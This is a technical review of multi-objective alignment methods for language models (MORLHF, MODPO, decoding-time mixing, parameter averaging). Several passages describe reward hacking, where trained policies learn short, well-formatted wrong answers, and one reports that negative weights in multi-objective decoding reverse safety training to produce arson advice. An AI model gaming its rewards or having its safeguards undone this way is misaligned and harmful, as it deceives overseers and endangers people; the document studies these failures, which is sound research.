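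Training then magnifies such errors. If the reward model for objective i overrates a response by ε, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of that response by exp(d_i·ε/β). With a harmlessness weight of 0.3 and β = 0.1, overrating a response's harmlessness by 0.5 makes its odds about 4.5 times what they should be. A reward model that is accurate on average can therefore still misdirect training, because the policy concentrates on responses whose errors are large and positive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists how these errors grow during optimisation among the field's most important open problems.

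### When the combined reward rises and the answers get worse

Over-optimisation occurs when the fitted reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this for single rewards, using a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as a central concern in RLHF and advises testing the finished model on new human judgements.

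Adding objectives might help, since a bad response would have to score well on several reward models at once. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, found some support for this. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO on prompts from a different source than the reward models' training data. The gold score fell during training with a reward model designed to separate quality from length, but rose steadily when they combined an ordinary reward model with a second one that scored attributes such as helpfulness and coherence.

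The same combination did worse than an ordinary reward model alone when Zhang and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 405 sampled answers. They blame the attribute model, which had less training data. A weak reward model can thus make a weighted sum perform worse even if the others are good.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found similar results in image generators. Training on a test of whether an image contains the requested objects led to pictures with missing backgrounds. Adding a second reward for human preference delayed this problem and made it milder, but it could still return with long training. The KL penalty mainly changed how soon the problem appeared, since runs with and without the penalty had similar faults at similar rewards.

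Two papers from autumn 2026 report a failure that can occur even when every reward is accurate. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on mathematics with equally weighted rewards for correctness, format and length. Within five training steps, the combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because the policy had learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% by the end. Accuracy does not always fall under these weights, since a weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, improved from 8.5% to 15.9%.

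Li and colleagues rewarded correct answers and answers under 200 tokens. After training on correctness alone, Qwen3-4B solved 63% of test problems in at least one of four attempts. With equal weights on the two rewards, it solved 22%, and its answers averaged nine tokens. With the weight on brevity reduced to 0.1, the model still solved only 21%.

That last result is surprising, because a weight of 0.1 still favors a real attempt over a short guess on many problems. Ignoring lucky guesses, a long attempt that succeeds with probability p earns 0.9p on average and a short guess earns 0.1, so the attempt earns more whenever p is above one in nine. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is part of the explanation. Suppose a group of eight responses has no correct answer and four short ones. With a brevity weight of 0.1, the rewards are 0.1 and 0, which GRPO rescales to +1 and −1, the same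 values it would produce with a weight of 0.5. The weight therefore cancels on hard problems, and the policy learns to be brief as fast as it would with a much larger weight. The division is not the only cause, since a variant of GRPO without it also fell to 21% with equal weights.

Pessimism about fitted rewards would not prevent this collapse, because correctness and length were scored by fixed rules, not estimated. There is less evidence of such a collapse when rewards are fitted to preferences. Yuan and colleagues also trained on scores from learned reward models, and adjusting the weights during training again gave consistent gains. These gains were smaller than in mathematics, and the rewards in this setting tended to rise and fall together.

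Li and colleagues' remedy gives credit for brevity only when the answer is correct. Each objective scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the reward is correctness × (1 + brevity)/2. Trained with this reward, Qwen3-4B solved 58% of the problems, and its answers were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. No direction vector can reproduce this reward, because it multiplies the two objectives.

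## Can the same optimum be reached without reinforcement learning?

With a single reward, DPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning but trains only on stored preference pairs. A weighted sum of rewards has no such pairs, because labellers record which response is more helpful and which is more harmless, but not which is better at weights of, say, 0.7 and 0.3. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues introduced Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO), which doesn't need these pairs. It trains on the labels for one objective and uses reward models to correct for the others.

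### From one objective's labels to the weighted optimum

The derivation begins like that of DPO, by writing the reward in terms of its own best policy. For the weighted reward, with π_d as the best policy for direction d, this gives

Σ_i d_i r_i(x,y) = β log(π_d(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Now pick one objective k that has preference pairs, move the other rewards to the right-hand side and divide by d_k:

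r_k(x,y) = (1/d_k)·[β log(π_d(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x) − Σ_{i≠k} d_i r_i(x,y)]

Under Bradley–Terry, the labels in D_k depend only on the difference in r_k between two responses to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. With π_θ as the policy in training, the loss is

L_MODPO = −E[log σ((β/d_k)·Δ − m)], averaged over the pairs in D_k

Δ = log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

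m = (1/d_k)·Σ_{i≠k} d_i·(r_i(x,y_w) − r_i(x,y_l))

Δ measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the winner. The margin m is the winner's total lead on the other objectives, with the lead on each objective i multiplied by d_i/d_k to convert it into units of objective k. If the winner is worse on the other objectives, m is negative and a smaller Δ is enough to fit the label, whereas a winner that is also better on them needs a larger Δ. With all the weight on objective k, the margin is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. MODPO adds two lines of code to the DPO loss.

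Zhou and colleagues also prove that this substitution, like the one in DPO, loses no generality.

### One pair by hand

Take the locked-car example again, with d = (0.7, 0.3) and β = 0.5, and let helpfulness supply the labels. Response A, the full instructions, leads response B, the locksmith answer, by 0.8 on helpfulness, so labellers pick A 69% of the time. A trails by 1.2 on harmlessness. When labellers pick A, the margin is

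m = (0.3/0.7) × (0 − 1.2) = −0.51

and the number inside σ is 0.71Δ + 0.51. Training starts at Δ = 0, where this predicts that A wins 63% of the time. The labels show 69%, so training raises A relative to B until 0.71Δ + 0.51 = 0.8. That gives Δ = 0.4, or odds of 1.5 to 1, which match the exact probabilities of 0.53 and 0.36. Ordinary DPO on the same labels would continue to Δ = 1.6, or odds of 5 to 1.

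With equal weights, the same labels have the opposite effect. The margin is now −1.2, so the initial prediction is a 77% chance that A wins. This is higher than the rate in the labels, so training lowers A's probability until the policy favours B by 1.5 to 1, even though it trained only on labels that mostly favour A.

### Small weights and missing labels

As d_k approaches zero, β/d_k and the margin both grow without limit, and at exactly zero the formula divides by zero. With a weight of 0.01 on helpfulness and 0.99 on harmlessness, the optimum for A against B is Δ = −2.36. Reversing the helpfulness preference would change it only to −2.39, so the helpfulness labels hardly matter, which is correct for such a small weight. However, the loss is very steep, because a change of 0.1 in Δ moves the number inside σ by 5. That number starts at 119 for pairs where labellers picked A and at −119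 for pairs where they picked B, so early in training the first kind of pair produces almost no gradient and the second produces a very large one.

Zhou and colleagues avoided this in their safety experiments by using a language model as the margin model. They trained it with DPO on harmlessness alone, so it also serves as the policy when helpfulness has zero weight. In their question-answering experiments, they used ready-made reward models for the margin and gave the labelled objective a weight of at least 0.1. When both objectives have preference pairs, a developer can also take the labels from whichever has the larger weight. Zhou and colleagues varied which dataset supplied the margin and found that no choice was clearly better.

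MODPO can work even when no objective has preference pairs. Choosing the winner of each response pair at random creates a dummy objective. Its fitted reward is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect the best policy. The real objectives all go into the margin.

MODPO reaches the same optimum as MORLHF only if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the margin rewards are correct, and the pairs cover the responses that matter. An error in another objective's reward model shifts the optimum exactly as much as it would in MORLHF. But MORLHF scores whatever the policy writes during training, including odd responses that a reward model overrates. MODPO scores only stored responses, so it never searches for such errors, but it also gets no feedback on new kinds of response that the policy starts to give.

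### Weighting losses instead of rewards

A simpler approach is to run DPO on both datasets at once and apply the weights to the two losses. Zhou and colleagues call this DPO loss weighting. It needs no reward model, but its optimum differs from that of the weighted sum of rewards.

Suppose both objectives have labels for the same pair. Response y₁ wins with probability p₁ on the first objective and p₂ on the second, and the weights are w and 1−w. Let u stand for βΔ, with Δ measured towards y₁. The weighted loss is

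−[w·p₁ + (1−w)·p₂]·log σ(u) − [w·(1−p₁) + (1−w)·(1−p₂)]·log σ(−u)

This is the ordinary DPO loss for one set of labels in which y₁ wins with probability w·p₁ + (1−w)·p₂. Writing logit(p) = log(p/(1−p)) for the inverse of σ, the two optima are

loss weighting: u = logit(w·p₁ + (1−w)·p₂)

reward weighting: u = w·logit(p₁) + (1−w)·logit(p₂)

Loss weighting averages the probabilities and then converts the average into a reward gap, while reward weighting converts each probability into a reward gap and then averages the gaps.

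| p₁ | p₂ | Weight on objective 1 | u, loss weighting | u, reward weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.3 | −0.25 | 0.41 |

The methods agree when labellers are nearly indifferent and diverge when they are nearly unanimous. For the pair with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.20, when the reference policy gives both responses equally often and β = 0.1, loss weighting favours y₁ by about 20 to 1 and reward weighting favours it by about 2,400 to 1. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.20 and a weight of 0.3, the two methods favour different responses.

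This is because logit(p) has no upper limit. Raising p₁ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the first objective's reward gap, but less than 0.01 to the averaged probability. Loss weighting therefore limits how far an objective with near-unanimous preferences can override another objective. This could be an advantage, since few datasets are large enough to distinguish 99% from 99.9%. But a developer who chose weights as exchange rates between rewards will not get those rates from weighted losses.

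The difference is clearer when the datasets have no prompts in common, as with the two halves of HH-RLHF. A model flexible enough to fit every pair would then match each dataset's labels regardless of the weights. The weights would matter only because a real model can't fit every pair, and training it on one dataset changes its answers to prompts from the other.

*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) takes, for each objective, a probability distribution over which response in a list is preferred, and trains the model towards the weighted average of these distributions. In the locked-car example, if each response's probability under an objective is proportional to exp(r), equal weights give averages of 0.36 for the full instructions, 0.28 for the locksmith answer and 0.36 for the refusal. Averaging the rewards before computing the probabilities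 gives 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31. Averaging the probabilities therefore ranks the locksmith answer last, while averaging the rewards ranks it first, because it scores fairly well on both objectives but highest on neither.

### How MODPO performed in 2023

Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on two tasks with 7-billion-parameter models. The safety task used the 10,000-example subset of BeaverTails and varied the weight on helpfulness from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The other task, long-form question answering from a supplied Wikipedia passage, combined human preferences with one of three rewards, for relevance, factual accuracy or completeness. The weight on human preferences was 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1.

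On both tasks they compared MODPO with MORLHF and with best-of-n, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest weighted reward. On the safety task they also compared it with DPO loss weighting and with "DPO soups", which average the parameters of two models, each trained on one objective.

Zhou and colleagues first ran the safety task with synthetic labels. They relabelled the data with two public reward models and later graded the results with the same models, so the true rewards were known. MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's at both β = 0.1 and β = 0.5, and better than those of loss weighting and DPO soups. Its advantage over MORLHF was larger at β = 0.5, though its KL divergence was also slightly higher there. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness, and MORLHF did slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that harmlessness is easy to learn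 through reinforcement learning because a model can achieve it by refusing to answer.

They attribute the weaker results of loss weighting partly to learning from two noisy datasets at once. The different optimum may also have contributed. Loss weighting sets a gap for each pair, and no single direction would reproduce all of these gaps. In theory, therefore, some other policy with the same KL divergence does better on both rewards.

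With the original human labels, MODPO again had a better front than MORLHF, this time measured by win rates against the starting model. GPT-4 judged harmlessness, but GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness because rating how well an answer served a harmful request would have violated GPT-4's content policy. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

MODPO also beat MORLHF on long-form question answering at similar KL divergence. The gap was clearest for relevance and factual accuracy, whose reward models give only +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence. Zhou and colleagues think these coarse scores made reinforcement learning noisier. The reward models used in training also graded the answers, so the test would miss answers that exploited the reward models' mistakes. Some models trained with a low weight on human preferences learned to copy passages from the source, which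 is a safe way to be accurate and complete.

The clearest result is that MODPO takes less computation than MORLHF. Training one model on the safety task took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with MORLHF, and on question answering it took 9.4 and 34.0. These figures exclude the one-off training of the margin models. MODPO still needs a separate run for each new weighting of the objectives, unlike DPO methods that give the weights to the model as an input.

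### Training a policy for every objective together

MODPO treats the other objectives' rewards as known. In the reward-free version of MOP, Xiong and Singh instead train one policy π_i per objective, at the same time. To get the policy for direction d, they raise each π_i's probabilities to the power d_i, multiply the results together, and rescale the product to sum to one.

This version keeps the pessimism or optimism of reward-based MOP, which depends on V_d, the best value that any policy could reach. To remove the rewards from V_d, start from

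β log Z(x) = r_d(x,y) − β log(π_d(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

The left side is the same for every response, so averaging the right side over any policy's responses gives the same answer. Xiong and Singh use the baseline policy, because they have already fixed the average reward under it at a constant C:

V_d = C − β·E_base[log(π_d(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

In the drain example, C is zero and the baseline policy always recommends the plumber. Pessimistic training gave that answer a probability of about one sixth, half the one third it had under the reference policy, so V_d is log 2 ≈ 0.69. The ordinary fit gave it a probability of 0.13, so V_d is 0.91.

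With L_i now standing for the DPO loss of π_i, summed over the pairs in D_i, the two problems become

offline: minimise η·Σ_i L_i(π_i) − β·E_base[log π_d(y|x)]

online: minimise η·Σ_i L_i(π_i) + β·E_base[log π_d(y|x)]

The extra term pulls the policy towards the baseline in the offline setting and pushes it away in the online setting, as in reward-based MOP. The term has less influence as data accumulate, so the optimum approaches that of MORLHF.

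Xiong and Singh describe the result as a "complicated joint optimization". The combined policy π_d depends on every π_i, so a developer with three objectives has to update three language models together. The gradient of the extra term for π_i is also hard to compute. It involves the average of ∇ log π_i over the baseline policy's responses, minus its average over responses from π_d. Estimating the second average requires generating new text from π_d during training, which ordinary DPO avoids.

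Without the extra term, the problem splits into one ordinary DPO run per objective, which removes the difficulty. Xiong and Singh did not test the joint version in their language-model experiments.

### Methods that change how the losses combine

Several DPO-based methods from 2025 and 2026 use no reward models, but they do not reach the MORLHF optimum. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, keep the developer's weights but change each training step. They add a correction to the weighted sum of the DPO gradients to help the objective that would otherwise improve least. They cap each objective's coefficient in the correction at that objective's weight, so that the correction does not favour an objective the developer cares little about.

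Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient of the weighted DPO loss is zero wherever this procedure converges. It therefore has the same target as loss weighting, which is 0.30 rather than 0.78 for the pair with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.20. The procedure may still take a better path to that target, and they report better trade-offs than existing methods on summarisation and safety with Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. They mistakenly criticise MODPO for needing separate reward models for different weights, when the same margin models work for every direction.

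*AMoPO* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) moves further from MORLHF. It also adds up weighted losses, but it replaces the log-ratio to the reference policy with the average log-probability per token, so nothing in the loss keeps the policy near its starting point. It also samples the weights instead of having the developer choose them. At each step, it draws a weight for each objective from a normal distribution whose mean and variance come from the model's token probabilities, so objectives on which the model is more confident tend to get larger weights.

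On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model won 63.9% of comparisons after AMoPO and 55.7% after MODPO. Fixed equal weights gave 63.6%, so the adaptive weights explain little of that gain. One likely reason is that the method's final rescaling keeps the weights close together. Average token probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 for two objectives would typically give weights of about 0.55 and 0.45. The adaptive weights helped a 32-billion-parameter model more, by 4 points. These tests measure overall quality, not whether a model makes the trade-off a developer asked for.

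Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-Decoupled*, also let the algorithm set the weights, aiming to improve every objective at each step. Suppose a model has two parameters, both DPO losses equal 1, and their gradients are (3, 0) and (−1, 1). Equal weights give an average gradient of (1, 0.5), and a small step in the opposite direction lowers the first loss but raises the second. The method instead uses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible, here 0.29 and 0.71. This gives a combined gradient of (0.18, 0.71), and a small step in the opposite direction lowers both losses at the same rate.

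Before choosing the weights, the method divides each gradient by its loss. An objective with a high loss and a small gradient is probably far from its optimum, so it gets more weight. Training can stop once no step would improve every objective. Many policies meet that condition, and the one training reaches depends on its path rather than on a direction the developer chose.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested the method on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, using two small instruction-tuned models. GPT-4o compared the models' answers with the best-rated ones in the dataset. The net win rate, wins minus losses, rose by 2.3 percentage points for Gemma-2-2b and 4.7 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The advantage over fixed equal weights was often tiny, such as 0.3 points for Gemma's helpfulness. The researchers note that these objectives often agree, and expect larger gains where objectives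 conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness do.

### One objective after another

Lou, Zhang and colleagues, in *Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025), train on one objective at a time, and their method does have the optimum of a weighted sum. The first round is ordinary DPO on objective 1, which turns the starting model π_0 into π_1 ∝ π_0·exp(r_1/β). The second round trains on the labels for objective 2, with π_1 as the reference policy and a margin that protects objective 1. Its optimum is

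π_2 ∝ π_1·exp((α·r_1 + r_2)/β)

where α sets the strength of the protection. Substituting the first result into the second gives

π_2 ∝ π_0·exp(((1+α)·r_1 + r_2)/β)

This is the MORLHF optimum for the direction (1+α, 1), measured from the original model. The margin works as in MODPO, except that it comes from the log-ratio between π_1 and π_0, so the method needs no separate reward model. Lou and colleagues use α = 0.1 and β = 0.1, which gives weights of 0.52 and 0.48 and an effective β of 0.048 when the weights are rescaled to sum to one. Because α is positive, the first objective always has the larger weight, and a developer who wants the second to have more weight has to reverse the order of the objectives.

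By the same algebra, running DPO twice with no margin (α = 0) gives the two objectives equal weights if the second round uses π_1 as its reference policy. In theory, then, the second round does not erase the effect of the first. Adding a margin with α = 0.1 should make little difference, since it moves the first objective's weight only from 0.50 to 0.52.

Lou and colleagues found a much larger difference. They trained Llama 2 models on helpfulness and then harmlessness, using data modified to make the two conflict more, and used GPT-4 as the judge. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with the margin beat the one trained without it 81.5% of the time on helpfulness prompts from HH-RLHF, but only 41.9% of the time on harmlessness prompts. The 13-billion-parameter version won on both, with 81.5% on helpfulness and 57.5% on harmlessness. Such a small change of weights should not produce these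 results. Two epochs of training on a limited set of pairs evidently did not bring both methods to their theoretical optima, so a shared theoretical optimum is weak evidence that two methods will produce similar models.

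## Can the trade-off be changed without training again?

The methods described so far need a new training run for each direction, which is impractical when every user should be able to choose their own balance. To avoid this, some researchers train one model per objective and combine the models afterwards, while others train a single model that takes the direction as part of its input.

### Multiplying single-objective policies

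An exact formula makes it possible to combine models. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, based a method called multi-objective decoding on it. Suppose π_i is the best policy for objective i alone, with the usual KL penalty of strength β. The solution for a single reward gives

π_i(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r_i(x,y)/β) / Z_i(x)

so exp(r_i/β) equals Z_i·π_i/π_ref. The best policy for direction d is proportional to π_ref·exp(Σ_i d_i r_i/β), which is π_ref multiplied by each exp(r_i/β) raised to the power d_i. Substituting for exp(r_i/β), and dropping each Z_i because it is the same for every response to a prompt, leaves

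π_d(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1−Σ_i d_i) · Π_i π_i(y|x)^(d_i)

When the weights sum to one, the exponent on π_ref is zero, which leaves the product that reward-free MOP uses, a weighted geometric mean of the single-objective policies. With the penalty inside the sum, as in MOP, the exponents are d_i/Σd_i, which sum to one, so π_ref always drops out. Xiong and Singh include an extra factor of π_ref in their main description of MOP, but this is a mistake that would count the reference policy twice. Their appendix gives the product without that factor.

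In the locked-car example at β = 0.5, training on helpfulness alone gives probabilities of 0.820 for the full instructions, 0.165 for the locksmith answer and 0.015 for the refusal. Training on harmlessness alone gives the same numbers in reverse order. Raising the first set to the power 0.7 and the second to the power 0.3, then multiplying, gives 0.247, 0.165 and 0.050. Dividing by their total gives 0.53, 0.36 and 0.11, the same probabilities as training on the weighted reward. With equal weights, the locksmith answer becomes the most likely at 0.43, although neither policy gives it more than 0.165. This happens because a geometric mean favours responses to which both policies give moderate probability over those that one of them almost never gives.

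This works only because of the KL penalty. Without it, the helpfulness policy would always give the full instructions and the harmlessness policy would always refuse. Neither would contain any information about the locksmith answer, so no rule for combining them could determine whether that answer was a good compromise. Shi and colleagues prove a general version of this.

A weak penalty causes a milder form of the same problem. At β = 0.1, the helpfulness policy gives the locksmith answer about once in 3,000 attempts, so training would rarely sample it and could easily get its probability wrong. Shi and colleagues bound the loss from such errors. If every log-probability in each π_i is within L of its correct value, the combined policy's value is at most 2·exp(C)·L below the optimum, where C is an upper limit on the KL divergence from π_ref to each policy. In the locked-car example, the factor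 2·exp(C) is about 5 at β = 0.5 but about 7,500 at β = 0.1, so the bound gives little assurance about policies trained with a weak penalty.

### Mixing one token at a time

The formula applies to complete responses, and there are far too many of those to compare, so multi-objective decoding applies it to one token at a time. At each step, every π_i assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. For each token, the method raises these probabilities to the powers d_i and multiplies them together, then picks the token with the largest product. This is equivalent to picking the token with the largest weighted sum of the models' logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities.

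The result is only an approximation because the method doesn't look ahead. Under the exact formula, the probability of a next token s is proportional to

Π_i π_i(s | x, text so far)^(d_i) × F(s)

where F(s) adds up the same kind of product over every way of finishing the response after s. If the policies agree on how to continue, F(s) is 1. If they disagree, it is smaller. Token-by-token mixing leaves F(s) out, so it gives too much probability to openings that lead to disagreement.

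Suppose there are only three possible answers to the locked-car question, and the weights are equal:

| Response | Helpfulness policy | Harmlessness policy | Exact formula | Token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Call a locksmith" | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| "First find a wire" | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.115 | 0.30 |
| "First ask the owner" | 0.006 | 0.594 | 0.115 | 0.30 |

Both policies start with "First" 60% of the time, so multi-objective decoding picks that word. The policies disagree completely about what comes next, so the method has to choose between two answers, each of which one policy almost never gives. Under the exact formula, "Call a locksmith" is nearly 7 times as likely as either answer. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working at the token level may make results worse.

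Even so, the method did well in Shi and colleagues' experiments with 7-billion-parameter models. On Reddit summaries, it combined one Llama 2 model trained for quality with another trained for faithfulness to the post, and its front was generally better than that of MORLHF. It was worse than MORLHF at balancing harmlessness and humour on an assistant task, and slightly worse than MODPO on BeaverTails. An approximation should not beat a method that optimises the weighted reward directly, so the MORLHF runs on summaries probably did not reach their optimum. The comparison also omits KL divergence, which Shi and colleagues could not measure for their method because it picks tokens without sampling from a distribution.

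The models only need to share a vocabulary, so they can differ in size. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and the other for general answer quality. With weights of 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15, the combination solved 45% of coding problems and had a toxic output rate of 0.6%, compared with 42% and 5% for the coding model alone. With roughly equal weights, it solved only 22% of coding problems, fewer than any of the three original models. The formula offers no guarantee here, because the models were not all trained from the same reference policy with the same penalty.

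Negative weights also work, as long as the weights still sum to one. With weights of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, the average harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88, and the combined model gave enthusiastic advice on setting fire to a house. Shi and colleagues conclude that this behaviour doesn't require training an unsafe model, because a model trained to be harmless already contains the necessary information. A developer who releases the separate models therefore can't stop others from reversing the safety training in this way.

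Multi-objective decoding has to run every model for every token. Low-rank adapters reduce the memory this takes. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters trained while the original model stays unchanged, so several adapters can share one copy of the model. Xiong and Singh use multi-objective decoding as a subroutine in projection optimisation, which needs policies for many directions.

### Averaging parameters

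A cheaper option at the time of use is to average the models' parameters and run the single model that results. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed this for models trained on different rewards. If θ_i stands for all the parameters of the model trained on objective i, the model for direction d has parameters

θ_d = Σ_i d_i θ_i

The method has two working hypotheses. The first, linear mode connectivity, is that an averaged model scores at least as high on every reward as the same average of the original models' scores. For example, if two models score 2 and 0 on helpfulness, the model halfway between them should score at least 1. The second is that the averaged models cover the Pareto front, so that for every direction, some average is optimal.

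Averaging parameters works even though neural networks are not linear, because all the models start from the same pretrained model and fine-tuning moves their parameters only a short way. Over short distances, a network's logits change roughly in proportion to the change in its parameters, so averaging parameters has nearly the same effect as averaging logits, which is what multi-objective decoding does. If the models differ only in a final linear layer, the two methods are identical. In an image-captioning experiment, Rame and colleagues found that averaging the models' predictions worked better than averaging their parameters, but took twice the computation when generating captions.

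Shi and colleagues give an example of how averaging can fail. Attention layers, which let a model relate one token to another, depend on the product of two matrices. Reversing the sign of both matrices leaves the product unchanged, so the altered model behaves exactly like the original. But averaging the two models sets both matrices to zero and destroys the layer. Fine-tuning from a shared start makes such a reversal unlikely, but training from scratch does not. Shi and colleagues also prove that, with a KL penalty, no average of the parameters is optimal in some cases.

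Rame and colleagues tested averaging on LLaMA-7B with PPO and adapters. They measured each front by the area between it and an ideal point, so lower numbers are better, unlike with the usual hypervolume. On news summaries, averaging scored 0.367 and MORLHF 0.340. On Reddit summaries, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186. Averaging thus needed only two training runs to come close to a front that MORLHF needed many runs to produce. Multi-objective decoding later did better than averaging on all three pairs of assistant objectives, and its overall reward was 12.8% higher when all three objectives had equal weight. Averaging with weights of 5 and −4 produced only the word "Start" over and over.

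### Training experts on mixed rewards

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show with a small example why the average of two single-objective optima can miss the best compromise. Take a model with just two parameters, u and v, and the rewards

r_1 = −(u−1)² − (v−1)²

r_2 = −(u−3)² − 4(v+1)²

The first reward is highest at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1). Averaging these points gives (2, 0), but the optimum for equal weights is (2, −0.6). The second reward falls off four times as steeply as the first when v, the second coordinate, changes, so the optimum lies closer to the second reward's best v. The weighted reward is −3.5 at (2, 0) and −2.6 at the optimum. Averaging the two models in different proportions helps only partly, since the best point on the line between them scores −2.86.

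Xie and colleagues instead train each expert on a mixture of the rewards. In their example, one expert uses weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and the other uses 0.4 and 0.6. The experts' optima are at (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71), and their average is (2, −0.58), which scores within 0.001 of the best possible. Because training on mixtures already puts both experts near the compromise, averaging moves them less and the curvature matters less.

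With m objectives, each expert is trained with weight b on its main objective and (1−b)/(m−1) on each of the others. The method finds the mixture of experts whose training directions average to the requested one. With two objectives and b = 0.8, a request for (0.7, 0.3) needs five sixths of the first expert and one sixth of the second. A request for (1, 0) needs 1.33 of the first and −0.33 of the second, so the mixture extrapolates beyond both experts.

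The choice of b is a compromise, because experts trained on similar mixtures behave alike and leave little to adjust between them. Xie and colleagues choose b with short trial runs. In a 2026 comparison, Lee and colleagues found that the front collapsed at some values of b, especially 0.6, which they identify as the value recommended in the original paper. At 0.7, Bone Soups had a larger hypervolume than Rewarded Soups on every pair of objectives for which they report hypervolume.

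### Giving the direction to the model

Decoding and averaging produce the intermediate trade-offs with a fixed rule, and training never checks how good they are. A model that takes the direction as input can practise on those trade-offs directly. Wang and colleagues train such a model with their method, Directional Preference Alignment, which repeats a simple loop:

1. Sample a prompt and a direction.
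2. Write the direction into the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message, and generate n responses.
3. Score each response on every objective and project the scores onto the direction.
4. Keep the response with the highest projected reward and discard the rest.
5. Fine-tune the model to produce the kept responses when it sees the same prompts and directions, then repeat.

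If the model generated all three locked-car answers, the direction (0.7, 0.3) would keep the full instructions and (0.5, 0.5) would keep the locksmith answer. Training on many such examples teaches the model to choose its answer based on the numbers in the system prompt. The loop has no KL penalty, so the strength of the selection depends on n and the number of rounds.

In 2024, Wang and colleagues applied the method to Mistral-7B, with helpfulness and verbosity as the objectives. Their reward model learned to predict numerical ratings, so it did not need the Bradley–Terry formula. An ordinary fine-tuned model can't follow a direction it has never seen, so they first trained a model to produce answers with requested scores and had it generate 80 responses per prompt. After that, each round used five directions per prompt and 16 responses per direction. They ran four rounds, each taking about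 60 GPU hours. Every round restarted from the original fine-tuned model and used prompts that the model generating the responses had not trained on. Each round also mixed in some of the dataset's original responses so that the model would not lose other abilities.

From the first round onwards, the model's front dominated the scores of Zephyr-β, which was trained with DPO from the same starting point and on the same prompts. Each round's front also dominated the previous one. But these scores came from the same reward model that selected the training responses. When GPT-4 Turbo judged answers on AlpacaEval 2, the new model was competitive with Zephyr-β but did not clearly beat it. Wang and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo have different preferences, so a model that closely fits one's preferences may not score well with the other.

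### Other ways to supply the weights

Some methods use target scores instead of weights. SteerLM, which Wang and colleagues used for their first batch of responses, can be given targets such as a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. Rewards-in-Context also puts target scores in the prompt and is trained by supervised fine-tuning. In both methods, some targets are impossible to meet. For example, no summary of *Romeo and Juliet* is very helpful in a handful of words, and Wang and colleagues warn that a model may respond unpredictably to such a request. A direction avoids this problem, because some achievable response always has the highest projected reward.

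Panacea puts the objective weights into the network itself. It uses adapters whose matrices are sums of simple components, each multiplied by a number called a singular value. Some components belong to particular objectives, and the method sets their singular values from the requested weights. Changing the requested weights therefore strengthens some components and weakens others without changing the prompt.

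COS-DPO makes the objective weights an input to the network and trains it on stored preference pairs with a weighted sum of DPO losses. For each choice of weights, it therefore aims for the model that minimizes the weighted loss, rather than the model that is optimal for the weighted sum of rewards.

MO-ODPO writes the weights into the prompt and generates new responses during training. For each pair of responses, it labels the one with the higher weighted reward as the winner and applies the DPO loss. A response that wins by 0.01 gets the same label as one that wins by 2. Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce MO-ODPO with adapters on Llama 2 7B, but their model gave much the same trade-off whatever weights they requested. They attribute the failure to their own set-up, because the original work trained all the parameters of a larger model for longer and did get a range of trade-offs.

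### Choosing which weights to train on

A model that takes the reward weights as input must be trained on many different weights. These are usually drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. It has one parameter α_i per objective. If every α_i is 1, all lists are equally likely. Larger values favour balanced weights, and values below 1 favour lists with most of the weight on one objective.

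No single setting suits every task. Lee and colleagues found that α = (5, 5) worked best of three fixed settings for harmlessness and helpfulness, but it made the front collapse for humour and helpfulness. Maximising the average score can also hide poor performance on some weights. If 10% of the training examples use difficult weights, a change that lowers the score by one point on those examples and raises it by one point on the rest still increases the average by 0.8.

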